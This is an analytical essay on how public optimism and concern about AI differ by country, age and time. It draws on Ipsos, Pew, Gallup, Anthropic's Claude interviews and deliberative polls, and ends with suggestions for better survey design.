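### Before ChatGPT

Richer countries were already less optimistic about AI before ChatGPT came out, at least in online panels. Ipsos surveyed 28 countries for the World Economic Forum in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (World Economic Forum, 2022) described "a clear divide" between rich and emerging economies. According to the country figures in Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), 63% of respondents in the average middle-income country agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% in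 the average high-income country. Contact with generative AI can't have created that 18-point gap.

People in poorer countries expected more good from AI but were no less afraid of it. AI products made 40% of people nervous in the average middle-income country and 39% in the average high-income one. The distance explanation does not easily account for this, since distance from harm should reduce fear in particular. People in poorer countries also felt closer to AI. In the average middle-income country, 60% said that AI products had already profoundly changed their daily life, compared with 41% in the average high-income one.

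Differences in sampling may explain much of the gap in expected benefits. Ipsos warned that its samples in 12 of the 28 countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and those 12 included every middle-income country except Argentina. In those 12 countries, an average of 65% saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 43% in the other 16. That gap is wider than the one between income groups.

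People in English-speaking countries were also nervous about AI before ChatGPT. Between 49% and 52% of people in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada said AI products made them nervous, compared with an average of 35% in the other 13 rich countries. The shares were similar in India (53%) and South Africa (52%), where many members of an online panel presumably answered in English. These six countries differ greatly in income and job exposure. Their similar answers could reflect shared news, or they could reflect how "nervous" was translated for the other countries.

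Surveys with probability samples found a different pattern in these years. For *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence*, Pew Research Center asked people in 20 places between October 2019 and March 2020 whether AI had been good or bad for society. In India, 67% said it had been good, but so did 72% in Singapore, 69% in South Korea, 66% in Taiwan and 65% in Japan. Americans and Britons were about evenly split, and in France only 37% said it had been good. The main divide was between Asia and the West, though Pew covered too few middle-income countries to show much about differences by income.

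South Korea and Singapore also had more robots per manufacturing worker than anywhere else, and people in most of the Asian places surveyed were relatively positive about robots taking over human jobs. So they were already calm about AI while living with an earlier kind of automation.

The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for a British safety charity, the Lloyd's Register Foundation, covers far more poor countries. In 2019 it asked about 150,000 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Lisa-Maria Neudert, Aleksi Knuutila and Philip Howard, 2020) reports that 49% of people in Latin America and the Caribbean expected mostly harm, compared with 47% in North America, 43% in Europe, 25% in Southeast Asia and 11% in East Asia. Latin Americans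 were therefore about as pessimistic as people in the much richer countries of North America.

The results of the 2021 poll, which covered 121 countries, look even less like an income gradient. The 2023 edition of Stanford's AI Index named eastern, northern and southern Africa as the most pessimistic regions, while Western Europe was among the more optimistic. Gallup did more of its interviews by phone that year because of the pandemic, so small changes since 2019 are weak evidence that opinion shifted.

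Earlier research on jobs is consistent with this. Wike and Stokes (2018), in *In Advanced and Emerging Economies Alike, Worries About Job Automation*, described widespread concern in ten countries, both rich and emerging. The large gradient before ChatGPT therefore seems to appear mainly in online panels. If a real gradient has appeared since, as Pew's recent results on job losses suggest, it supports the distance explanation better than a long-standing one would.

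### One jump in nervousness

In Ipsos' surveys, the average share of people across countries who were nervous about AI rose from 39% in late 2021 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. If nearness to harm were driving nervousness, one would expect a steadier climb, because AI use and the list of jobs AI could do both kept growing after 2023. A sudden rise in many countries at once looks more like a reaction to news, which falls under *c* in the model.

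Optimism rose too, though more slowly. The average share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI went from 52% in 2021 to 55% in 2024 and 59% in 2025, according to Ipsos figures that Stanford HAI presents. The list of countries changed between surveys, so the averages are hard to compare exactly.

In 2026, Ipsos found that the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI had fallen from a year earlier in 17 of 28 countries. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 17 of 28 countries would show a fall about 17% of the time, so the result could be the start of a decline or chance.

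Nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, the most in any country Ipsos surveyed, while excitement rose by only two. With 30 countries, sampling error alone would produce a largest rise of about five to seven points, so much of India's rise is probably real. The rise would fit the distance explanation if the city dwellers in Ipsos' panel had started to see AI as a threat to software and call-centre work, but Ipsos didn't ask why they were nervous. India was also the most nervous of the 28 countries surveyed in 2021.

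Pew's repeated surveys cover only a year so far. Lippert reports growing awareness of AI between 2025 and 2026 and "growing concern in some places". By АПН's figures, the share of people mainly concerned about AI rose by five points in Canada, to 50%, and by four points in Australia and Brazil. Only Canada's increase exceeds the usual margin of error, and the difference is small.

These countries are also unrepresentative of the rest, because АПН lists those with the most concern in 2026, and countries where concern has just risen are more likely to be on such a list. Italy tied with the United States for the most concern in 2025, at 50%, but wasn't among the top four a year later, so concern there can't have risen. Brazil is poorer than the other countries on the list, yet concern there rose about as much as in Australia.

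KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* compares surveys that Gillespie's team ran in 17 countries in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and again in 2024. People became less trusting of AI and more worried about it as use spread. Thirteen of the 17 countries are rich, so the comparison gives little evidence about poorer ones. GZERO Media says that Public First's June 2026 poll points to "a growing gap between countries", but a single poll can't show whether a gap is growing.

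### The United States

The United States is the best-documented case because Pew Research Center has asked Americans its question about concern and excitement six times. The figures come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | Mainly concerned | Equally concerned and excited | Mainly excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
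| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the 15-point rise in concern came between December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the summer of 2023. Few Americans had much contact with generative AI in those months. In July 2023, Pew found that only 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT. But they had read a great deal about it, including an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a statement by leading researchers that AI could cause human extinction.

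Concern then stayed flat while use spread. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that the share of adults who had used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Use has such a small effect on the national figures that comfort among new users can't have hidden much growth in fear of harm.

A change in survey method doesn't explain the jump either. The jump came before June 2024, and Pew Research Center (2026) notes that it ran its American panel entirely online until then.

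Expectations about jobs have changed more recently. The share of Americans who think AI will lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, though general concern rose by only one point. Pew had asked about this before only in the United States, according to TechSpot, so we cannot yet tell whether people in less exposed countries changed their minds as quickly.

### Young adults

The flat national figure hides large changes among Americans of different ages.

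| Age | Concerned, 2021 | Concerned, 2023 | Concerned, 2024 | Concerned, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. In 2023 the youngest adults were 19 points less concerned than the oldest, but by 2026 the difference was four points.

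This is some of the best evidence for the distance explanation. Adults under 30 have most of their careers ahead of them, and they hold many of the junior jobs that employers could most easily give to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found in American payroll records that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since generative AI came into wide use. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

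Between 2024 and 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, followed by those aged 30 to 49, those 65 and over, and those aged 50 to 64. Ranking the groups by how much their concern rose, or how little it fell, gives the same order. With only four age groups, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24.

The rise also counts against the idea that using AI makes people comfortable with it. Young adults use AI more than older people do, so if that were true, they should have become more comfortable.

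But the oldest Americans are the most concerned, and most of them don't have jobs. People aged 50 to 64 became slightly more likely to expect job losses and much less likely to be concerned, so fear for jobs can't be the only thing affecting these figures. Young adults also worry about much more than work. Many think AI will make creativity and human connection harder to come by, and among those who use chatbots, as many say the tools hurt their creativity as say they help it. A student who feels that a chatbot has made her a worse writer is close to a harm that an index of job exposure wouldn't measure.

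News may matter more than experience here as well. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) argues that AI causes far fewer job losses than people think, and that alarming headlines are adding to the pessimism. It says remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners may explain some of the weak hiring of young office workers. A graduate who can't find a job may blame AI whatever the real cause. Her fear would then come from her own unemployment, but it wouldn't be evidence that AI had harmed her.

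The youngest group's membership has also changed. People born in five of the twelve birth years it covered in 2026 were too young for the 2021 survey, so some of the rise may come from new adults who were warier to begin with. Pew could check this by comparing the answers of panel members who responded in both years.

In most of the countries in Pew's 2025 survey, young people were still less concerned about AI than older people. If the distance explanation is right, they should turn against AI, as young Americans have, when employers in their own countries start giving junior work to it, and this should happen later in Nairobi than in Toronto. If news is responsible, young people who read American media could turn against AI sooner, regardless of local hiring.

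### Did concern rise most where AI spread most?

No published study appears to test across countries whether optimism falls as AI spreads. Ipsos surveyed 26 countries in both 2021 and 2026, which allows a rough test. Nervousness rose by about 12 points in the high-income countries and about 8 in the middle-income ones. The two groups were equally nervous in 2021, so the high-income countries are now slightly more nervous, which is the direction the distance explanation predicts.

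The four-point difference could still be due to chance. If the changes in individual countries typically differ from their group's average by about seven points, the margin of error on the difference is five to six points. Rich countries also differ from poorer ones in their news, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could have made nervousness rise faster in rich countries.

As AI spread between 2021 and 2026, people in most of these countries became both more hopeful and more afraid. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose in 20 of the 26, which would happen only about once in 200 times if rises and falls were equally likely.

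Nervousness about AI doesn't seem to have risen more in countries where a growing share of people felt AI had changed their lives. Ipsos asks in each survey whether AI products have profoundly changed people's daily life in the past three to five years. Across the 26 countries, the change in that share has a correlation of about 0.05 with the change in nervousness. With so few countries, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.4, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

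Sampling error would hide part of any real effect. If *R* is the share of the differences between countries' measured changes that is real rather than noise, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If both questions have a reliability (*R*) of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35 on average. Ipsos' question is also a poor measure of closeness to harm, because a shopkeeper whose sales have doubled because of AI and a translator who has lost her clients to it would both say that AI has changed their lives.

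Job exposure scores don't help much with this because most of them describe a country's mix of jobs, which changes slowly, while the share of that work AI can do has changed quickly. A better test would follow workers in exposed and safe jobs within the same country and compare how their views of AI change. Suppose worry rises by 15 points among German office workers and 9 points among German builders. National news and politics reach both groups, so the six-point difference is a fairer estimate of the effect of exposure. If the difference were two points in India, where employers have replaced fewer people, that would support the distance explanation much more strongly than any comparison of national averages.

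Pollsters could prepare for such a test now by recording respondents' occupations in detail whenever they ask about AI, particularly in countries where few people have yet lost work to it.

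## What public optimism can and cannot say about what people want from AI

Even if a fall in optimism were well measured, a government couldn't infer from it what citizens want it to do about AI. Someone can be excited by AI, expect it to eliminate jobs, want it to teach her son mathematics, and want the law to keep it out of courtrooms. Her answer to one general question about AI wouldn't separate these views.

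### Feelings, forecasts, wishes and policies

General questions about AI may not distinguish between how it makes people feel, what they expect it to do, what they want from it in their own lives, and what rules they want for it. Pollsters have asked about all four, though rarely in the same survey.

| Type of answer | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Do AI products make you excited? | 53% agreed on average in 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
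| Forecast | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs in your country? | A median of 46% said fewer in 2026 (Pew) |
| Wish | What would AI do for you if you had a magic wand? | 19%, the largest group, wanted to do better work (Anthropic) |
| Policy | Should AI products have to disclose that they use AI? | 79% agreed on average in 2025 (Stanford HAI) |

Dreksler and colleagues similarly separate what people think about AI from how they feel about it and how they act. In the database of AI surveys they used, the vast majority of questions were about what people think.

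People who are optimistic about AI often also want rules for it. In the 2025 Ipsos data that Stanford HAI presents, 59% of people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, and 79% wanted those products to disclose that they use AI. These figures add up to 138%, so at least 38% of people must have agreed with both. But disclosure is a mild rule, and respondents give up nothing by supporting it.

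Comparing India and the United States is a better test, and it suggests that optimism about AI does not mean wanting less government. Indians are much less worried about AI than Americans. Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports on 250 Indians and 300 Americans who discussed devices such as glasses that record what the wearer sees. Both groups wanted users to control what the devices capture, but Indians slightly preferred to let the government decide how people may use them in public, while Americans preferred to leave that to individuals.

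Some surveys make it hard for people to say they want both progress and rules. Ipsos and Google asked people to choose either advancing science, medicine and other fields or protecting industries through regulation. Stanford HAI reports that the share who chose science and medicine ranged from 46% to 71% across 19 countries. A person who wants new cancer drugs and wants them checked has no good answer to this question. Even so, at least 29% of people in every country chose regulation.

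### How officials, companies and think tanks use the figures

*Is the Global South More Optimistic Than Prepared for AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares optimism about AI products with an International Monetary Fund index of how ready countries are to adopt AI. Developing countries are more optimistic but less prepared, and CSIS calls this gap a "golden opportunity" for American partnerships on standards, skills and exports. It links this opportunity to the Trump administration's plan to sell American AI technology abroad as a complete package.

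A person who likes AI products may not want American ones. In seven middle-income countries Pew surveyed in 2026, more people trusted China to regulate AI than trusted the United States. Low preparedness could also be a reason for a country to go slowly with AI, since the index covers the laws and skills people need to protect themselves as well as to use the products.

American officials have used optimism figures at home too. David Sacks, while advising President Trump on AI, contrasted Chinese optimism with American pessimism and warned that the United States could lose its lead because of that pessimism. In *A Matter of Choice* (2025), the United Nations Development Programme reported from its own survey that about 70% of people in less developed countries expected AI to make them more productive. It argued that governments should build on this hope by investing in people's skills. Campaigners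 for stricter rules also cite polls, usually ones showing how worried Americans are.

Officials have good reasons to use these figures. Without them, officials would hear mainly from companies and lobby groups, particularly about poorer countries, which Dreksler and colleagues say are badly underrepresented in AI surveys. General questions also cost little to repeat, so a government can use them to notice that opinion is turning before voters punish it, as they did over data centres in Virginia.

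The same optimism figure can support opposite policies. A minister who learns that 80% of her citizens are hopeful about AI could conclude that they want it quickly, or that they are easy targets for bad products and need protection. If only 30% are hopeful, she could tighten the rules or pay for an advertising campaign. She can't use the poll to choose, because nobody asked respondents about either policy. Optimism figures are more useful for deciding where to ask further questions than for setting policy.

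### What 80,508 Claude users wanted

During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about what they want from AI. Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude, asked a fixed list of questions and made up its own follow-ups. In total, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic had first tried the tool on 1,250 professionals.

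Claude then labeled each person's transcript with one main wish and any number of concerns, and rated the person's overall view of AI from 1 to 7. Anthropic reports that 67% scored 5 or higher, which it counts as positive, and that this share was at least 60% in every country. The share who were not positive ranged from 24% in sub-Saharan Africa to 36% in Western Europe.

Concerns differed more by region. About 18% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. North Americans worried more than average about a lack of rules and oversight. Western Europeans worried more than average about surveillance and privacy (17%). In East Asia, only 7% mentioned surveillance, while 18% worried that people would lose the ability to think for themselves.

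Worry about jobs and the economy predicted people's overall view better than any other concern. Across the 12 regions, the share of people who had this worry correlates at about 0.73 with the share who were not positive. That fits the distance explanation, but some of the link may exist because Claude rated both the worry and the overall view from the same transcript. A person who talked at length about losing her job would probably get a lower overall score for that reason alone.

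The interviews are most useful for showing what people hope to get from AI. Many first talked about productivity, then about their families when the interviewer asked why productivity mattered to them. A Colombian office worker said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. More people in Africa, South Asia and Latin America wanted help starting a business without the money or staff they would otherwise need, while more in North America wanted help managing a busy life.

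An optimism rating would hide differences in what people want. A Ugandan who can't find investors and an American caring for dying parents could both score 6 out of 7, but a government that wanted to help them would do quite different things for each. The Ugandan might need a way to take payments from abroad, and the American might need a home nurse more than any software.

Open-ended questions can also show how a hope and a fear are connected. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Ipsos' separate statements can show that someone is both excited and nervous, but not whether both feelings are about the same thing.

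A company held these interviews with its own customers, so they mostly miss people who tried Claude and gave up on it, or who lost their income to AI and cancelled their subscription. The interviewer asked first about people's hopes and then about ways AI could develop that would go against them, so fears unrelated to those hopes might never have come up. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* points out that the interviewer was the company's own product. Some people may have held back criticism to be polite to it.

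Anthropic acknowledges most of these limits. It published the transcripts from the first test, so outsiders can check that smaller set. For the larger study, it could ask independent researchers to sort a random sample of transcripts and compare their results with Claude's. That would reveal sorting mistakes but wouldn't add the people missing from the study.

People can also like an AI product without trusting the company that makes it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* found that 55% of people trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. In Anthropic's own research on Americans' views, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Users' enthusiasm for a product therefore doesn't mean they would let the company make those decisions.

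### Should hope from far away count for less?

If the distance explanation is even partly right, some people are hopeful about AI because they haven't seen how it can harm them. One could argue that policymakers should give that hope less weight, much as a doctor gives less weight to a patient's consent if nobody has told the patient about the side effects.

A stronger version of the argument uses the idea of an adaptive preference, a wish shaped by the limited options a person has had. The philosopher Jon Elster developed the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes without choosing to or noticing, because wanting what he can't have is unpleasant. Elster concluded that satisfying people's wishes is a poor measure of justice if injustice has shaped those wishes.

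The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they learn to be content with very little. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he described a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. The widows were generally worse off, but a government that relied on those answers would have directed medical care to the men.

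Hope about AI doesn't look much like either case, because a Nigerian who hopes that AI will teach her children wants more than she has, while Elster's fox and Sen's widows want less than they might. Elster also discussed the opposite tendency, wanting things because they are out of reach, which is closer to what critics suspect about hope in places where AI has barely arrived. That suspicion can be tested, because this kind of desire should fade once people have access to AI.

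Sen's worry applies better to particular uses of AI. Suppose a village has no doctor and a woman there says she is happy to take medical advice from a chatbot. She may still prefer a doctor and be sensibly taking the best option available, or her preference may have adapted, so that she now believes people like her don't need doctors. A pollster could find out by asking whether she would choose the doctor or the chatbot if both were free and nearby. The answer matters because a minister could use her satisfaction with the chatbot as an excuse never to send a doctor.

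Serene Khader, a philosopher, warns in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) against assuming that deprived people have distorted wishes, since many are making careful trade-offs among bad options. Discounting their hopes could also do practical harm. If regulators in rich countries dismissed hope in Nigeria as naive and slowed the spread of AI tutors, they would be disregarding Nigerian parents' views, and Nigerian children would bear most of the harm.

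Fears can be badly informed too. Among the Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed, 18% talked about AI taking people's work or income, but only about a fifth of those had seen it happen. Another 28% talked about economic gains, and about two-thirds of them had already had some. Hopes were based on experience more often than fears were, as one would expect among people who chose to keep using Claude. This is therefore weak evidence about the public, but it does show that discounting uninformed opinions would mean discounting many fears as well as hopes.

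Knowing a lot about AI doesn't reliably make people pessimistic about it either. In a US comparison that Stanford HAI presents, 73% of AI experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The experts know the technology better, but they also earn their living from it and are less likely than a payroll clerk to be harmed by it, so their optimism also deserves some discounting, for a different reason.

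A consistent policymaker would therefore have to discount nearly everyone's opinions. It makes more sense to give people information about benefits and harms and see which of their opinions change.

### What people think after discussing it

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a group meant to represent the public, give its members balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussions. Participants in the discussions get far more information than the headlines and forecasts in most experiments provide.

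In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held such a poll online over a weekend, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) also reports how many participants thought AI has a positive impact.

| Country | Positive before | Positive after | Change in points |
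|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |

Hope rose in all four countries after a weekend of similar arguments, though it should have fallen if it depended on ignorance. The gap between Brazil and the United States hardly changed, from 27.8 points to 27.3. It should have narrowed if Brazilians had been more hopeful only because they knew less. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* notes that the shift towards positive views was marked among people who had been unfamiliar with AI, whose hope or fear one would most expect to be uninformed.

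Participants in Spain and the United States became more positive even though they also learned about a flaw in chatbots. In both countries, the share who agreed that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points.

Brazilians, the most optimistic of the four publics, became more optimistic after the discussions, but they also became stricter about some uses of AI and more insistent on consent. On a scale from 0 to 10, their support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.15 points relative to the control group, the largest change on any proposal in Brazil. Support for the same practice rose by 0.57 points if the chatbot told users and let them delete their history. Brazilians rated the version with these safeguards 2.9 points higher than the one without them before the discussions, and about 4.2 points higher afterwards.

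These results warrant caution. The changes in general opinion are for participants only and do not subtract any change in the control group. Participants came from a volunteer panel, and only 9.4% of those who answered the first survey took part. About 60% of the Americans had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, far above the share who had used ChatGPT in Pew's survey three months earlier. These figures are hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' description of the participants as highly representative.

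The subject of the discussions matters even more. Participants spent the weekend on questions such as whether chatbots should flirt or cite their sources, so they may not have thought hard about unemployment. Meta, which sells AI products, chose the countries. Participants also enjoyed the event, rating it at least 8 out of 10 in every country, and this may have made them more positive about AI.

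Later polls included more middle-income countries. In October 2024, Meta and Stanford brought together about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in several countries came to see AI as considerably more beneficial. Participants were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without showing what they were doing. Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that they consistently preferred transparent AI that left users in control.

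The Indian results follow the Brazilian pattern. In *Deliberating AI in India*, Serban found that approval rose most, by 17.9%, for letting users choose what an AI agent remembers about them. Support for letting agents act on their own fell if the agents weren't transparent. Participants also answered more factual questions correctly than before, so they became more demanding as they learned about AI.

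At a forum in November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States said which tasks they would give to an AI agent. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were happy with low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks when there were safeguards. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that needs the user's final approval.

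Deliberative polls have so far shown that people attach conditions to their hope when asked about them, but not that hope in poorer countries is a mistake that information would correct. Nobody seems to have run such a poll on AI and jobs in both a highly exposed country and a less exposed one, which would be the fairest test of whether distance makes hope naive. If Filipinos became more worried after a weekend discussing the future of call centres, while Germans didn't change their minds, the case for discounting hope in poorer countries would be much stronger.

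### The median country and the average person

Even if every opinion counts equally, someone has to decide how to combine them. Pew usually reports the median country, which gives Sweden as much weight as India. A company or an international agency may care more about the average person.

The two can give opposite answers. Suppose country A has 100 million adults, of whom 60% think AI will do more good than harm. Country B has 10 million adults, of whom 30% think so. With only two countries, the median is halfway between them, at 45%, so a pollster would report that most people in the typical country aren't hopeful. To find the view of the average person, one has to weight each country's share *p* by its adult population *N*:

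$$P = \frac{\sum_i N_i\,p_i}{\sum_i N_i} = \frac{100 \times 60\% + 10 \times 30\%}{110} \approx 57\%$$

Most people in the two countries combined are therefore hopeful. Both reports would be correct.

In Pew's 2025 survey, 19% of Indians and 50% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI. Weighting the two countries equally gives an average of about 35%. Weighting them by adult population gives about 25%, because India has roughly four times as many adults. A global figure for opinion on AI therefore depends heavily on how the pollster weights India.

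Weighting matters less when people in different regions give similar answers. About 29% of Anthropic's interviews were with North Americans, who make up about 5% of the world's population, but weighting the regions by population raises the share of people with a positive view only from 67% to about 70%. Whom Anthropic reached within each region is a much bigger problem, and population weights can't fix it.

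Whether to count countries or people depends on the decision. Governments negotiating a treaty each have to answer to their own citizens, so the number of countries in favour matters. For a chatbot that people everywhere will use, counting people seems fairer. Neither method accounts for how much each person stands to gain or lose.

### What a better survey would ask

Dreksler and colleagues found that support for AI varies widely by use, so a better survey would ask about particular uses rather than whether AI is good for society. For example, it could ask whether a chatbot should be allowed to mark school exams, refuse a loan, or advise a patient when no doctor is available. The answers would also be easier to compare between countries, because "exam" and "loan" mean much the same thing in Lagos as in London, while "AI" may not.

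A better survey would make people choose between things they want. Nearly everyone likes both safety and speed, so asking about them separately produces two large majorities and little guidance. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives an example of a better question, which asks whether people want an agent to ask for permission even if that makes it slower.

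Pollsters can measure such trade-offs by showing each respondent two versions of a service, with features varied at random, and asking which they prefer. If the service is medical advice from an AI system, one version might take a day and the other four, and a nurse might or might not check the answer. If a nurse's check makes people 15 points more likely to choose a version, and each extra day of waiting makes them 5 points less likely to, then people would wait about three extra days for the check. A health ministry could use that figure to decide how many nurses to hire. If people in Kenya would wait one extra day and people in Germany five, that difference would also show how their circumstances affect what they want, which a gap in excitement doesn't.

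The deliberative polls showed that the conditions people set on a use of AI can matter as much as the use itself. A survey could ask people who oppose AI in hospitals whether they would accept it if a doctor had the final say, and ask people who support it whether they still would if the hospital kept their records. Some apparent optimists and pessimists would probably turn out to want the same conditions on AI in hospitals.

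The hardest question is who should bear the risk. If a bank in Manila replaced its call centre with AI, a million customers might each save $10 a year ($10 million in total), while 2,000 workers each lost $4,000 a year ($8 million in total). A poll of 1,000 people drawn from both groups would include about two workers and would almost certainly find a large majority in favour.

To find out whether the change was acceptable, a pollster would interview a few hundred of the workers separately. She would ask whether they would agree to it if the bank made up their lost pay, and for how long they would need the money. She would also ask the customers whether they would accept a saving of $2 instead of $10 so that the bank could afford the payments.
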